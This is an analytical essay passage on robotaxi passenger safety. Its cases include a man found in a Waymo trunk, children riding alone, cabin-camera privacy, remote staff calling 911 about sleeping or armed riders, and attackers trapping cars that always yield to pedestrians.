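KABC's *Woman finds stranger in Waymo trunk during ride in LA* (2025) describes her video of the encounter, in which she asks the man what he is doing there and he complains that the car won't let him out. According to CBS News' *Woman in Los Angeles found man inside Waymo trunk before ride*, she pulled her daughter away, cancelled the ride and called 911. Police removed the man and detained him on the sidewalk. They made no arrest and told FOX 11 that no crime had occurred, according to the station's *Woman finds man hiding in trunk of self-driving Waymo in Los Angeles*.

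Waymo said the previous rider had left the trunk open, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Waymo problems'* (2025). The man said that "the people" had put him in the trunk. Both accounts may be true, since somebody or something must have closed the tailgate behind him.

Neither the car nor Waymo's staff appears to have noticed him before the woman did, although the car probably had several clues. The latch switch should have registered that the tailgate stayed open after the rider left. The exterior sensors, which track pedestrians around the car, should have registered a person who walked up to the rear and never walked away. His track would have ended at the car's bodywork because he was inside, as the woman's did in the Cruise crash because she was underneath. His head also rose above the rear headrests in the video, according to The Star's *A woman's Waymo rolled up with a stunning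 surprise*. If he sat up like that during the drive, a rear-facing cabin camera could have captured him.

Waymo did not tell the Los Angeles Times whether its sensors could detect someone in the trunk, or whether the man could have got out on his own. US rules have required an emergency release handle inside the trunks of new passenger cars since 2001, but they exempt cars with a rear hatch, such as the Jaguar I-PACE, which made up Waymo's paid California fleet at the time. The exemption makes sense in a family car, where the driver would hear someone calling from behind the seats, but in an empty robotaxi there may be nobody to hear them. The person would also be in the part of the car that crumples in a rear-end collision.

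The police finding doesn't support the suspicion of some commenters on the video that the man was waiting to attack a rider. But the car could not have distinguished a trapped man from an attacker, and it brought him to a mother and her daughter. The reports don't make clear whether the mother planned to travel too. If the girl had boarded alone without looking behind the seat, she would have been shut in with a stranger.

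Waymo called the experience "unacceptable" and said it was making changes. It also told CBS News that it already had ways to deal with such situations, and it reminded riders to double-check a car before getting in. That advice is sensible, but it relies on the next rider to inspect the car, which a blind rider or someone arriving in the dark may not be able to do.

No public document appears to describe what Waymo changed. Seven weeks after the incident, Waymo filed its Passenger Safety Plan, which lists the main updates since the previous March. The list includes a way for riders to honk the horn and a new tool for arranging replacement cars, but nothing about the trunk. Waymo notes that the list is incomplete. In May, the CPUC's staff asked for more information about unaccompanied children and major disruptions. They approved the plan on August 14, and CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice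 Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), which explains the approval, doesn't mention the trunk either. Waymo may well have fixed the problem without announcing it. It has some reason to keep the details from people who might want to hide in its cars, but it could still report whether the cars now check the cargo area and how often the check fails in tests.

### Strangers in the seats

The driver's seat should be the easiest place to detect an intruder, because riders are never allowed to sit there. Waymo tells riders in its rules that it monitors the steering wheel, pedals and other important controls. In downtown Los Angeles, a 33-year-old man got into the driver's seat just after a passenger had left and tried to put the car in drive, but it didn't respond. A Waymo employee ordered him out through the car's speakers and called the police when he refused, according to NBC Connecticut's *Man arrested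 after trying to steal a self-driving taxi in Los Angeles*. AZFamily's *How Waymo prevented a man in LA from stealing driverless vehicle* (2025) describes another attempted theft in the city, in January 2025, in which an employee immobilised the car and called the police.

The same rule would work for the cargo area, since nobody should ever be there either. The back seat is harder because Waymo allows up to four riders per car, and the account holder can bring guests. A friend and someone who jumped in at a red light can look identical on camera. Software could look for differences in behaviour, such as entering partway through the trip, but a rider may also stop to collect a friend.

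Counting passengers is easier than establishing who belongs in the car. InsideEVs reported that after five friends squeezed into a Waymo on Halloween night, the car pulled over and a support agent told them through the speakers that they were over the limit. The car would not continue until one got out. If a stranger joins a lone rider, counting wouldn't help because two people are within the limit, so Waymo depends mainly on the rider to press the support button or call 911.

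Locks prevent some of these problems. A Waymo unlocks when the rider taps the app or when it detects that the rider is close, and it has a lock button on the screen inside. Unlocking by proximity means the rider doesn't have to tap the app, but it may also let in someone standing beside them. Unlocking only the door that the rider approaches would reduce the risk.

### Children riding alone

In California, a Waymo account holder must be at least 18, and anyone younger must travel with an adult account holder. Elsewhere, Waymo's rider rules allow accounts for ages 14 to 17 in the Phoenix area, but its *Fully autonomous FAQs* gives the ages as 13 to 17 and adds Nashville. Under the rider rules, adults also may not order a car for someone else.

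Some parents book rides for their teenagers anyway, because a robotaxi can take a teenager to practice while they are at work. The booking comes from a valid adult account, so the app accepts it, and Waymo has to detect the child after the car arrives. In 2026, riders began to report calls from support agents during trips. *Waymo is carding some riders. It's a new form of flattery* (2026) describes a video in which an agent tells a 31-year-old rider that a notification has come in about a minor in the car and asks her age.

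In another case, the agent asked a woman whether she was over 18 and whether she was the account holder, then let her continue. She apparently didn't have to show identification, according to Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo*. A check like this is only slightly awkward for an adult, but a 16-year-old can pass it by lying. Asking for a document would be stricter, but Waymo would then also be collecting identity papers from adults who merely look young.

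Once the operator's staff are sure that a rider is a child, the safest response is usually to finish the trip, because stopping early could leave a 12-year-old on an unfamiliar street. The operator can suspend the parent's account afterwards, which Waymo lists as a possible penalty. In May, Waymo described to CPUC staff its detection measures and what it does when it identifies a child riding alone. The CPUC staff's published summary gives neither the steps nor any figures on how many children the system catches. They found the plan complete, which doesn't establish that it works.

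Waymo and the unions that represent some human ride-hailing drivers disagree about whether Waymo's trips with unaccompanied minors break the law. In March 2026, the unions filed a complaint asking the CPUC to fine Waymo and suspend its permit. Waymo admits that its cars have carried unaccompanied minors. According to the CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026), Waymo argues that the CPUC's 2020 decision stops minors from chartering a car but doesn't stop the company from transporting them. Waymo also accuses the unions of hypocrisy, because human drivers carry unaccompanied minors against the rules too.

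Waymo's reading fits the order the unions accuse it of violating, which concerns who may charter the service. But the 2020 document also contains the sentence "No one under 18 may travel unaccompanied, regardless of whoever chartered the vehicle". Piedmont Exedra's *Complaint says Waymo violated state permit by transporting unaccompanied minors* (2026) quotes it and adds that the CPUC rejected Waymo's request to change the rule. That makes it hard to believe the regulator meant to allow these trips. The first written arguments are due on December 7, and a ruling should follow by late February if the schedule holds. In a separate proceeding, the CPUC is considering what safeguards it would require before letting driverless cars carry children alone.

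### Recording the cabin

The case for constant monitoring is strongest when a rider can't ask for help, for example because a stranger has taken their phone. But people can't watch every trip. If the average trip lasts 15 minutes, 500,000 trips a week put riders in about 740 cabins at any moment. In practice, software has to examine the images and alert a person when something looks wrong.

Riders have reason to dislike being monitored. They may be kissing, crying or discussing a medical result, and a taxi driver who sees or hears them doesn't usually keep a video. After a police force joked on Facebook in July 2026 that Waymo knew where parents' teenagers were, Michigan Public (2026) reported questions about how much privacy passengers can expect.

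Under its current policy, Waymo records video inside the car during trips. It sets no fixed period for deleting the recordings, but promises to keep personal information no longer than reasonably necessary for its purposes, which include investigations, safety and improving its products. It may disclose information to the police in response to a legal request. Cruise was only slightly more specific, saying in *Cameras inside the car for safety and support* that it ordinarily kept cabin video for "short periods of time" but could keep it longer for legal reasons or disputes.

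Waymo's staff can review recordings in some circumstances and watch live video in urgent ones, according to *Waymo Is Trying to Crack Down on Solo Kids in Driverless Cars*. The company says it does not use facial recognition to identify riders. This protects their privacy, but it also means the software can't confirm that the person in the seat is the one who booked the ride.

Better detection can require more recording, because engineers need many images of real cabins to train software to recognise a child asleep on the floor. Gizmodo's *Waymo Considering Using In-Vehicle Cameras to Sell Ads and Train Its AI* describes a leaked draft of an app page that would let riders opt out of having their data, including interior camera images, used to train generative AI. Waymo replied that the draft contained inaccurate placeholder text. It said that it uses such data to train models for safety,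 cleanliness and finding lost items, among other purposes, and that the page would let riders opt out. An opt-out is reasonable, and staged recordings with actors could supply many of the rare cases, including people in trunks.

Checking for people between rides, when the car is supposed to be empty, avoids most of the conflict between safety and privacy because nobody has a right to be inside. The software can process one set of images on board and delete them if it finds no one. Radar doesn't produce a recognisable picture. A sensor in the cargo area that worked only after each drop-off could have detected the man in Los Angeles without recording any paying passengers.

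## When staff stop a ride or call 911 about a rider

A rider who booked the trip can still do something unexpected, such as falling asleep, collapsing, going into labour or firing a toy gun out of the window. The ADS can keep driving normally in all these cases, so remote staff have to decide whether the ride should continue. They may also have to decide whether to send paramedics or armed police to someone they can see and hear only through a cabin camera and a voice link.

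### From a prompt to an open door

If a rider doesn't get out at the end of a trip, staff try to wake them before calling anyone. The Passenger Safety Plan in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004 (Tier 2)* (2026) lists most of the tools staff have. TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, a Bloomberg article from July 2026, describes what happens in practice.

1. The car can prompt the rider on its screen and through its speakers, as it does for riders who haven't buckled up.
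2. A rider support agent speaks through the speakers and looks at the rider through the cabin cameras. The agent can do this unasked if the car's diagnostics indicate a need.
3. The agent can pass the case to the Event Response Team, whose members train in both rider support and contact with the authorities.
4. If the rider still doesn't react, company protocols often require staff to call 911.
5. Firefighters, paramedics or police open the door and try to wake the rider in person.

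Ditto Kasendar, an interior designer in Los Angeles, fell asleep in a Waymo on the way home from a birthday party in 2025. A Waymo assistant repeatedly tried to wake him over the speakers, then called 911. He remembers firefighters opening the door to ask if he was OK, nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended.

An hour is far too long if the rider is seriously ill. The American Heart Association has estimated in its guidelines that survival from cardiac arrest falls by 7% to 10% for each minute without CPR or a defibrillator. A rider whose heart had stopped at the destination would almost certainly have died before those firefighters arrived. Waymo's staff may have had a good reason to wait, such as being able to see Kasendar breathe. But the passage on medical events in the company's plan doesn't limit how long they may keep trying, and a limit of a few minutes would be easy to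 add.

Zoox riders can press an emergency call button above their seats, on the screen or in the app. It connects them to a support representative, who contacts first responders if necessary. The button doesn't help an unconscious rider. Tesla has a First Responder Interaction Plan and an Emergency Response Guide, according to the City of Dallas's *Launch of Tesla Robotaxi Services* (2026). Documents of this kind mainly tell crews how to handle the car once they reach it, after someone has already decided to call.

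### Sleepers in Austin and San Francisco

Police and firefighters in Austin call these cases "sleepers". Roger Patterson, a commander with Austin-Travis County Emergency Medical Services, said the city recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. Only about 3% of them, or roughly three, ended with a trip to hospital.

Patterson told a city council meeting in April 2026 that the calls were "very resource-heavy". One reason is that Austin's dispatchers treat the rider as a possible heart attack patient if the remote assistant can't tell whether the rider is breathing. According to the Austin Chronicle, Waymo sent nobody to an April 29 committee meeting where Patterson and other responders described problems with its cars. The company said it had already answered the city's questions about an earlier emergency.

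In early 2023, three San Francisco agencies made the same complaint about Cruise to the state's utilities regulator. They said Cruise's staff had called 911 three times in about two months because a rider didn't answer over the car's voice link. Police and firefighters found only sleeping passengers, according to Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of*. Cruise's permit at the time covered 30 driverless taxis, which ran from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. People are more likely to be drunk or tired at those hours, so the rate doesn't apply to a service that runs all day.

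Officials in Austin said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025. That is about five calls a week for the city's crews. San Francisco officials repeatedly declined to give Bloomberg a figure, and the operators don't publish one. By January 2026 Waymo was providing millions of rides a quarter in California, so the calls probably came from fewer than one ride in 10,000.

### When a 911 call is worth making

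Let p be the chance that an unresponsive rider has a real emergency, B the benefit of prompt help if they do, and C the cost of sending a crew. Calling 911 is worthwhile if

pB > C, or equivalently p > C/B

If p is Austin's 3%, staff should call when help in a real emergency is worth more than 33 times the cost of a dispatch. At an invented but plausible $1,000 per dispatch, the city spends about $33,000 for each rider who goes to hospital. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it weighs safety rules. By that measure, the calls would be worth their cost if they saved a life in about one of every 400 of those hospital trips, and they very likely save lives more often than that.

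Patterson's objection is more about crews who might be needed elsewhere than about money. If one dispatch in a thousand caused someone else's death by delaying a crew, C would rise from $1,000 to about $14,000. The calls would then have to save a life in about one of every 28 hospital trips, and it is much less certain that they would. Calling is therefore easy to defend when a city has ambulances to spare, but harder when every crew is busy.

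The 3% figure is only a rough guide to p. It comes from about three patients, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 9%. It also counts hospital trips rather than emergencies. Paramedics can reverse an opioid overdose or treat low blood sugar in the car, and the patient may then refuse to go, while a drunk rider with nothing else wrong may go as a precaution. The figure is also an average over riders whose risks differ. A man of 25 snoring outside his flat at 2 a.m. is far less likely to be ill than a woman of 70 who has slumped sideways at noon.

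The figure also applies only to riders whom staff could not wake. If Waymo called 911 as soon as a rider overstayed, p would be much lower, because most people wake up when a loud voice says their name.

A breathing sensor, such as the cabin radar that can find a hidden person, would help staff tell harmless sleepers from riders with an emergency. Suppose it detects normal breathing in 95% of harmless sleepers, but also in 30% of riders with an emergency, because someone having a stroke usually still breathes. Of Austin's 99 riders, about 92 would show normal breathing. About one of those 92 (1%) would have an emergency, as would about two of the other seven (roughly 30%), compared with 3% of all 99 riders.

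A 1% risk may still justify sending someone, but an attendant could go instead of an ambulance crew. Waymo has roadside crews, and robotaxi operators already pay nearby gig workers to close doors that riders leave open. An attendant who arrived within ten minutes could knock on the window, shake the rider's shoulder and call 911 if the rider didn't respond. The table applies the invented sensor figures to the 99 riders.

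| Arrangement | Ambulance crews sent at once | Emergencies that wait for an attendant |
|---|---|---|
| Call 911 for everyone | 99 | 0 |
| Call 911 unless the sensor reports normal breathing, in which case send an attendant | 7 | 1 |
| Send an attendant to everyone first | 0 | 3 |

The second arrangement looks best. It would spare the city more than 90 urgent dispatches, and although one patient would have to wait, that patient would be breathing. It works only if the attendant is close by, so staff would have to call 911 whenever nobody could get there quickly. They would also have to keep watching the sensor, because a drunk rider can vomit and choke before the attendant arrives.

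MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) describes a proposed ordinance that would instead require a human monitor in every driverless rideshare vehicle. It was due for a final vote on October 1, and the mayor, who had criticised it, could veto it. A monitor could wake a sleeping rider in seconds and would help with many other problems, from strangers in the trunk to lost children. But if fewer than one ride in 10,000 ends in a 911 call about a sleeping rider, preventing those calls can't justify the cost by itself.

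### Births and other medical emergencies

On December 8, 2025, a woman on her way to the University of California, San Francisco medical center gave birth in a Waymo. *A San Francisco woman just gave birth in a Waymo robotaxi* (Har, 2025) reports that the rider support team detected "unusual activity", called the rider and alerted 911. The car carried on and reached the hospital before emergency services reached the car. Another rider had previously given birth in a Waymo in Phoenix.

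Waymo didn't explain how it knew something was wrong. Its statement credited the support team, but Bloomberg, citing NBC News, attributes the detection to the vehicle. Software that can recognise a woman in labour might also recognise a seizure or a collapse. But if an agent happened to be looking at the cabin, or heard the mother shouting over an open voice call, another rider's emergency might be missed.

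The car didn't have to divert, since the hospital was already its destination. In its plan, Waymo says rider support will call 911 if emergency services need to go to the car, but doesn't mention sending the car to a hospital. Riders can change the destination themselves on the screen or in the app, which also has a button for dialling 911. So someone in labour, or a friend travelling with a sick rider, could redirect the car without waiting for support, which typically answers calls within 60 seconds.

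Whether the car should continue, divert or stop depends on where treatment can begin soonest. Suppose an ambulance would take eight minutes to arrive. If the hospital is six minutes away, driving there saves two minutes, provided staff have phoned ahead and someone is waiting to lift the patient out. If the hospital is 15 minutes away, the car should stop somewhere an ambulance can easily reach, because a moving car is hard for a crew to meet.

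In a cardiac arrest, even eight minutes may be too long. The car could stop, unlock its doors and ask passers-by for help through its outside speakers, which Waymo already uses for other messages. On a busy street, someone might then start CPR within a minute or two.

David Margines, a product director at Waymo, argues that its cars can be safer in an emergency than a taxi whose driver may not know what to do. That may be true for a conscious rider. In San Francisco, the mother's car kept driving smoothly and staff called for help. But most drivers could at least open the back door and check whether an unconscious passenger was breathing.

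### Two teenagers with a toy gun

Waymo's procedure for suspected crime is shorter than its procedure for sleeping riders. If rider support sees or learns of "potentially criminal behavior" during a trip, it ends the trip, lets the car pull over somewhere safe and calls 911. As written, the procedure is the same whether the rider is a 15-year-old with a beer or a man with a rifle.

On July 6, 2026, staff followed this procedure with two 15-year-old boys in San Mateo, California. *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (Ding, 2026) reports that a bystander photographed them hanging out of the car's windows. Police say the boys were drinking and shooting Orbeez, which are soft water beads, into the street. The gun was a toy that someone had painted over. 404 Media's *Cops Say Waymo Snitched on Teens* describes a photo of it that the police posted.

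Waymo's staff called 911 at about 2 p.m. The police department told NPR that the caller reported that occupants who might be intoxicated were shooting a "firearm" from a moving vehicle (*Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, 2026). *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police*, by Petrow-Cohen, describes the department's video, in which at least five officers with weapons raised and a police dog then approached the car. Nobody was hurt. The officers released the teenage boys to their parents, and prosecutors were still considering charges.

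Accounts differ on how the car ended up waiting for the police. According to the headline of Petrow-Cohen's article, Waymo delivered the boys to the police, but according to the article itself, the car stopped in a parking lot and stayed there until officers arrived. Ding reports that Waymo remotely sent the car into the lot. The police told NPR that the car was disabled. The accounts are consistent if staff ended the trip, the ADS drove the car into the lot, and staff then kept it from leaving. None of these accounts suggests that the car drove to a police station.

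A police spokesperson told CNN that Waymo's staff had said to the boys that the car was having trouble, as a "ruse" to keep them inside while officers got into position (Stumpf, *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids*). The police stress that the doors were unlocked and the boys could have left. But people who think their taxi has broken down have little reason to get out, and the boys had no warning that armed officers were coming.

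The ruse increased the risk to the boys, because a teenager who doesn't know that the police are outside may turn around quickly with the toy gun still in his hand. If the gun had been real, the ruse would have been easy to defend, because it would have kept a gunman in one place and away from pedestrians. Waymo's procedure doesn't mention misleading riders, and the company didn't answer when Ding asked whether it had told the boys that the car was pulling over.

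Calling the police was reasonable, because an agent looking at a cabin camera can't be expected to tell a painted toy from a real gun, and people on the pavement couldn't either. But the agent could have added that the gun might be a toy and that the riders looked very young. The officers would probably still have drawn their weapons, but they would have had a reason to hesitate before firing.

### A rifle and a handgun

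The same procedure worked as intended two months later. Shortly before 4 a.m. on September 4, 2026, Waymo pulled over one of its cars in San Francisco's Richmond District after detecting what it called a violation of its terms "involving a firearm", and alerted the emergency services. Police made a high-risk stop, found an AR-style ghost gun (a homemade weapon with no serial number to trace), and arrested a boy and a girl on firearms charges, according to *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle* (Landymore, 2026). This scene might have looked much the same to a remote agent as the one in San Mateo.

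In the third case, the rider had done nothing wrong. Stefano Scalia, a former firearms instructor, found a loaded pistol on the back seat of a Waymo in San Francisco's North Beach in November. Paoletto reports that Scalia at first took it for a novelty lighter. He unloaded it, then pressed the support button.

KQED's *Waymo Says It’s Reviewing Customer Service After Passenger Finds Loaded Gun* gives Scalia's account of what happened next. The agent told him that Waymo doesn't permit weapons in its cars, implying that the gun was his. He pleaded with the agent to escalate the call and stop the car. A second operator heard his story, then said they would tell the police that he was "in a Waymo in north beach with a gun". Scalia got out and called 911 himself to say that the gun was in the car and that he would be standing outside, unarmed.

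Waymo gives a different account of the second conversation. It says its Event Response specialist told Scalia that he was innocent and that the police would hear exactly what had happened. It says the specialist then told 911 that the rider was a firearms instructor who had found the gun and unloaded it, and that he was waiting outside, unarmed. Recordings of the two calls could show which account is accurate. Waymo hasn't disputed Scalia's description of the first agent, and it says it is reviewing its customer service in the case.

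Apart from the neighbourhood, the words Scalia attributes to the second operator would have described the two young people with the rifle just as well. Officers would not learn from such a report that the man in the car was the one who had asked for help. If they hear only that someone in a Waymo has a gun, they will prepare for an armed suspect, and they could shoot a rider who reaches for his phone or holds up the pistol to hand it over.

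To make a safer report, the agent would first say who raised the alarm, then where the weapon is, whether anyone is holding it, what the rider looks like and where he will be standing. The dispatcher also needs to know if the agent is unsure about any of this. Staff could also put the rider on the line with 911 so that the police hear the story first-hand.

Because Scalia knew the police were coming, he could protect himself by leaving the gun behind and waiting in the open. This is a good reason to tell riders about a 911 call by default, and to allow a ruse only when someone appears to be in immediate danger. A ruse would have been hard to justify in San Mateo once the car had stopped in a parking lot, unless the boys were still shooting at people.

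### Privacy, duty and who pays

The San Mateo police called the stop "wholly appropriate" and praised Waymo for reporting the boys. Some commenters on the department's post worried about surveillance. Scholars who spoke to NPR mostly accepted that a company may have to act when a rider is in danger or endangers others, but disagreed about how closely it should watch riders.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert at the University of Toronto, compared cabin cameras to a taxi driver watching passengers in the mirror. He thinks Waymo has a compelling interest in protecting its vehicles. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University, said a car with nobody else in it feels private, so riders may forget they are on camera. Alessandro Acquisti of the MIT Sloan School of Management noted that laws already impose duties to report and even to protect. He would object if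 companies used those duties as a pretext for collecting identifiable data about everyone, and he challenged the idea that they have to monitor people at all.

Schneier's comparison is fair for a driver's glance, but a driver doesn't usually send a recording to the police. In San Mateo, the decision on charges depended partly on video from inside the car. Acquisti's alternative is most convincing for sleeping riders. With a radar that detects only whether someone is breathing, staff could answer the dispatcher's main question without showing anyone the rider's face, but they couldn't use it to tell a toy gun from a rifle.

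Waymo says its support team watches live video only in urgent circumstances, but it hasn't explained what prompted anyone to check on the boys. If a pedestrian phoned in, or an exterior camera showed the boys leaning out of the windows, the case involved no routine monitoring of the cabin. If software had been checking the cabin for misconduct, riders should know what it looks for.

A reasonable policy would base the response on danger instead of on whether the rider may have broken a law. Staff should call 911 about an apparent gun, because failing to report a real one could be fatal. For underage drinking alone, staff could speak to the riders and contact the adult whose account the riders used. Under Waymo's current wording, staff would call the police in both cases.

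Discussing riders who fall asleep, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argues that local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving. He says a company loses much of its incentive to solve a problem when somebody else takes it on. Fire crews want the companies to agree on common procedures. Tom Dwiggins, fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, said his firefighters can't look up how to open each company's doors during a four-minute response.

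But the rescue made Kasendar more inclined to ride with Waymo. He paid only the original $8 fare, and the city paid for the firefighters.

A city could charge operators for these calls. At Austin's rate, a fee of $1,000 per call would cost Waymo about $132,000 a year. But a fee for every call could tempt staff to wait even longer than they did with Kasendar. Charging only when a rider turned out to be asleep would have much the same effect, since staff can't know that in advance. An annual payment based on the number of rides would avoid this problem, but operators would no longer save money by needing fewer crews. The city could reduce the payment for operators that send their own attendants and can show that they call 911 promptly when a rider isn't breathing normally.

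## People who block, threaten or attack the vehicle

If a driverless car always stops for a person in front of it, someone who wants to frighten the riders, rob them or wreck the car can stand in front of it to keep it from moving. The riders can't take over, because Waymo's software doesn't let them drive, and the Zoox robotaxi and Tesla's Cybercab have no steering wheel.

### Playing chicken with a car that always yields

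In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) uses the game to analyse what happens when a pedestrian and a car reach a crossing together. Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, wrote it as a summary of his journal paper *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles and Cities*. The table illustrates the idea with invented payoffs in seconds lost, where a collision counts as a loss of a million seconds.

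| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian 0, car −10 | Pedestrian −1,000,000, car −1,000,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian −10, car −10 | Pedestrian −10, car 0 |

Suppose a pedestrian would lose 1,000,000 seconds by crossing in front of a car that keeps going, and 10 seconds by waiting. Crossing is then worthwhile if the chance that the car keeps going is below one in 100,000. If one human driver in 1,000 is drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop, the average loss from crossing is 1,000 seconds, so a sensible pedestrian waits. If a driverless car fails to yield only once in a million times, the average loss is one second and the pedestrian goes first. In Millard-Ball's model, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, the pedestrian likewise yielded to a human driver but not to a self-driving car.

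Millard-Ball adds that the car must have enough room to brake, which the Waymo in Santa Monica lacked. A car waiting at a red light has already stopped, so anyone can safely step in front of it.

A pedestrian who wants to cross the road delays the car by only a few seconds, but an attacker wants to keep it where it is. As long as the car is certain to yield, the attacker has no reason to leave.

### Do people take advantage?

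*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes an online game in which 55 participants each drove a virtual car toward a one-lane bridge while a self-driving car approached from the other end. They played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. If a participant drove onto the bridge out of turn, the self-driving car backed off to avoid a collision. About 85% of participants took advantage of this at least once.

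When any of 37 participants bullied the car this way, the software honked, then blocked the bridge for about 18 seconds in the next round. Most of the 37 stopped after a few rounds, while the 18 participants who faced an always-cautious car bullied it many more times. But the penalty worked because each participant kept meeting the same car. Someone who blocks a robotaxi may never meet that car again, and a robotaxi that blocked the road in return would also delay its own rider. The participants were also drivers with only a few cents at stake, so the 85% can't be used to estimate how many pedestrians would behave this way.

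In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a real vehicle with 27 pedestrians, who made 20 crossings each. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and a passenger could stop it by releasing a switch. When a collision looked possible, its software chose between full and half speed at random, using probabilities from a game-theoretic model, so pedestrians could never be sure that it would slow down. The pedestrians won 57% of these conflicts. That doesn't show who would win on a street, because the experimenter kept adjusting the vehicle's starting position to make the contests close.

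The passenger had to make three emergency stops in the 540 crossings. In each case, the pedestrian said they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive if nobody had been there to stop the vehicle. This fits Millard-Ball's argument, although very few people tested the passenger in this way. The pedestrians' choices best fitted a model in which they treated a collision as no worse than losing three seconds. They knew the vehicle would not be allowed to hit them, so Soni and Fox suggest they were partly avoiding the discomfort of having it come too close.

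Outside the laboratory, many people make room for a vehicle. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) covers about 300 encounters in areas shared by pedestrians and vehicles. Pedestrians changed their path in 36%, moved aside in 13%, and stopped to let the vehicle pass in 7%. These people were not hostile to the vehicle, and they may not have expected it to yield every time.

One determined person can cause repeated trouble. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) quotes press reports about a man who stopped in front of Waymos, threw eggs at them and placed orange cones around them. Waymo counted at least 30 such attacks. The cones could block a car even after the man stepped away, so a rule that let cars leave once nobody was nearby would not have freed it. A remote assistant who recognised the prank could suggest a path between the cones, if there was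 room.

### Trapped inside

On May 9, 2026, two men attacked a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson at Pierce and Lombard streets in San Francisco. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), which draws on a San Francisco Chronicle article, reports that the car stayed still after one man grabbed the bumper. The men smashed its windows and climbed on it, while remote support declined Watson's request to move the car. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy.

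Watson was in the front passenger seat when the windshield shattered. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson had no way to sound the horn. Yet in January, Waymo's Passenger Safety Plan had already listed a way for riders to honk among its recent updates. Perhaps Watson's car didn't have the feature, or he couldn't find it during the attack.

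In an earlier attack, in January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers, tried to lift the car, and threatened to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. Waymo's support line told them it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be OK with the doors locked, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026). After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, who moved away from the car, and it drove off.

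A person can be close to the car without being in its path. The man alternated between windows, so he may have left the road ahead clear several times. A car accelerating at an ordinary 2 m/s² covers 9 metres in three seconds and reaches 13 mph, about as fast as many adults can sprint. Driving off with a man at the side window could injure him if he is holding a door handle or has a foot near a rear wheel. But if the cameras show that he isn't touching the car and has room to step back, waiting for him to leave seems too cautious.

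Other riders have been trapped for less time or by less violent people. In 2024, two men stood in front of Amina Green's Waymo in San Francisco and harassed her. She felt like "a sitting duck" but still considered Waymo safer than a ride-hailing car, because human drivers had made her uncomfortable or watched videos while driving. In May 2025, five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles and banged on the windows for about five minutes. He thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Their views are reasonable, since a frightened driver can make an attack worse, but neither rider faced an attacker who was smashing through the glass.

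### What the car, its staff and the riders can do

Locking the doors is Waymo's main defence, and riders can do it from the screen. A lock may keep out someone who only tries the handle. In late 2024, a man at Market and Sanchez streets in San Francisco pawed at a Waymo's door, knocked on the window, waved a knife and then walked away, according to Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo*. But windows can be broken, and Fulop believed the man would have got through if he had kept hitting one.

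The horn could attract help or startle an attacker. It could also anger the attacker or draw a larger crowd, so the rider is probably the best person to decide when to use it. Waymo has not said whether its remote staff can also sound it.

Reversing makes sense if the person is in front and the road behind is clear. The ADS has rear-facing sensors, and a remote assistant can suggest a path. But two attackers can block the car at both ends, and a car that reverses quickly may hit a bystander. Waymo does not appear to have disclosed any rule for reversing away from an attacker.

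Edging forward would require software or staff to override the rule about people nearby. Waymo's 2 mph tool and Tesla's low-speed remote driving could physically move the car, but the companies describe both as ways to reposition badly placed cars, not to escape from people.

Rerouting helps if it happens before the car reaches the trouble. Riders can change the destination, and dispatch software could steer other cars around a street where someone has just attacked one. In Denver, this might have spared some of the later cars, unless the man drove to another block. The operator has to avoid cutting off a whole neighbourhood because of one attacker.

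Riders are sometimes safer getting out than staying in, especially if the attackers are interested only in the car. Fulop's group stayed inside because the man was threatening to kill them. Gazetteer SF describes women who got out of a Waymo while men jumped on and off it, and who then couldn't get back in because the doors had locked. Remote staff should be ready to unlock the doors again. The advice to stay inside also needs an exception for fire. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown broke a Waymo's windows and threw a lit firework inside. Waymo confirmed to Popular Science that the car was empty (*A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco*), but a rider would have had to get out immediately.

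Riders can call the police themselves or press the emergency button in Waymo's app to ask support staff to do it. Police officers are best equipped to remove an attacker, but they may arrive too late. They reached Fulop shortly after his six-minute ordeal ended. Waymo can also send an employee to drive the car, but that person is unlikely to arrive any sooner.

Only the operator can withdraw its cars from an area. Waymo suspended service in downtown Los Angeles after people burned several of its cars during protests over immigration enforcement in June 2025. A suspension protects future riders but doesn't free a car that a crowd has already surrounded, and it can strand people who were counting on a ride out. The operator has more time to make this decision than to rescue a trapped rider, and can often make it before any trouble starts. The Chinatown attack, for example, happened during Lunar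 New Year celebrations, whose date and location were known in advance.

### Driving slowly through a hostile group

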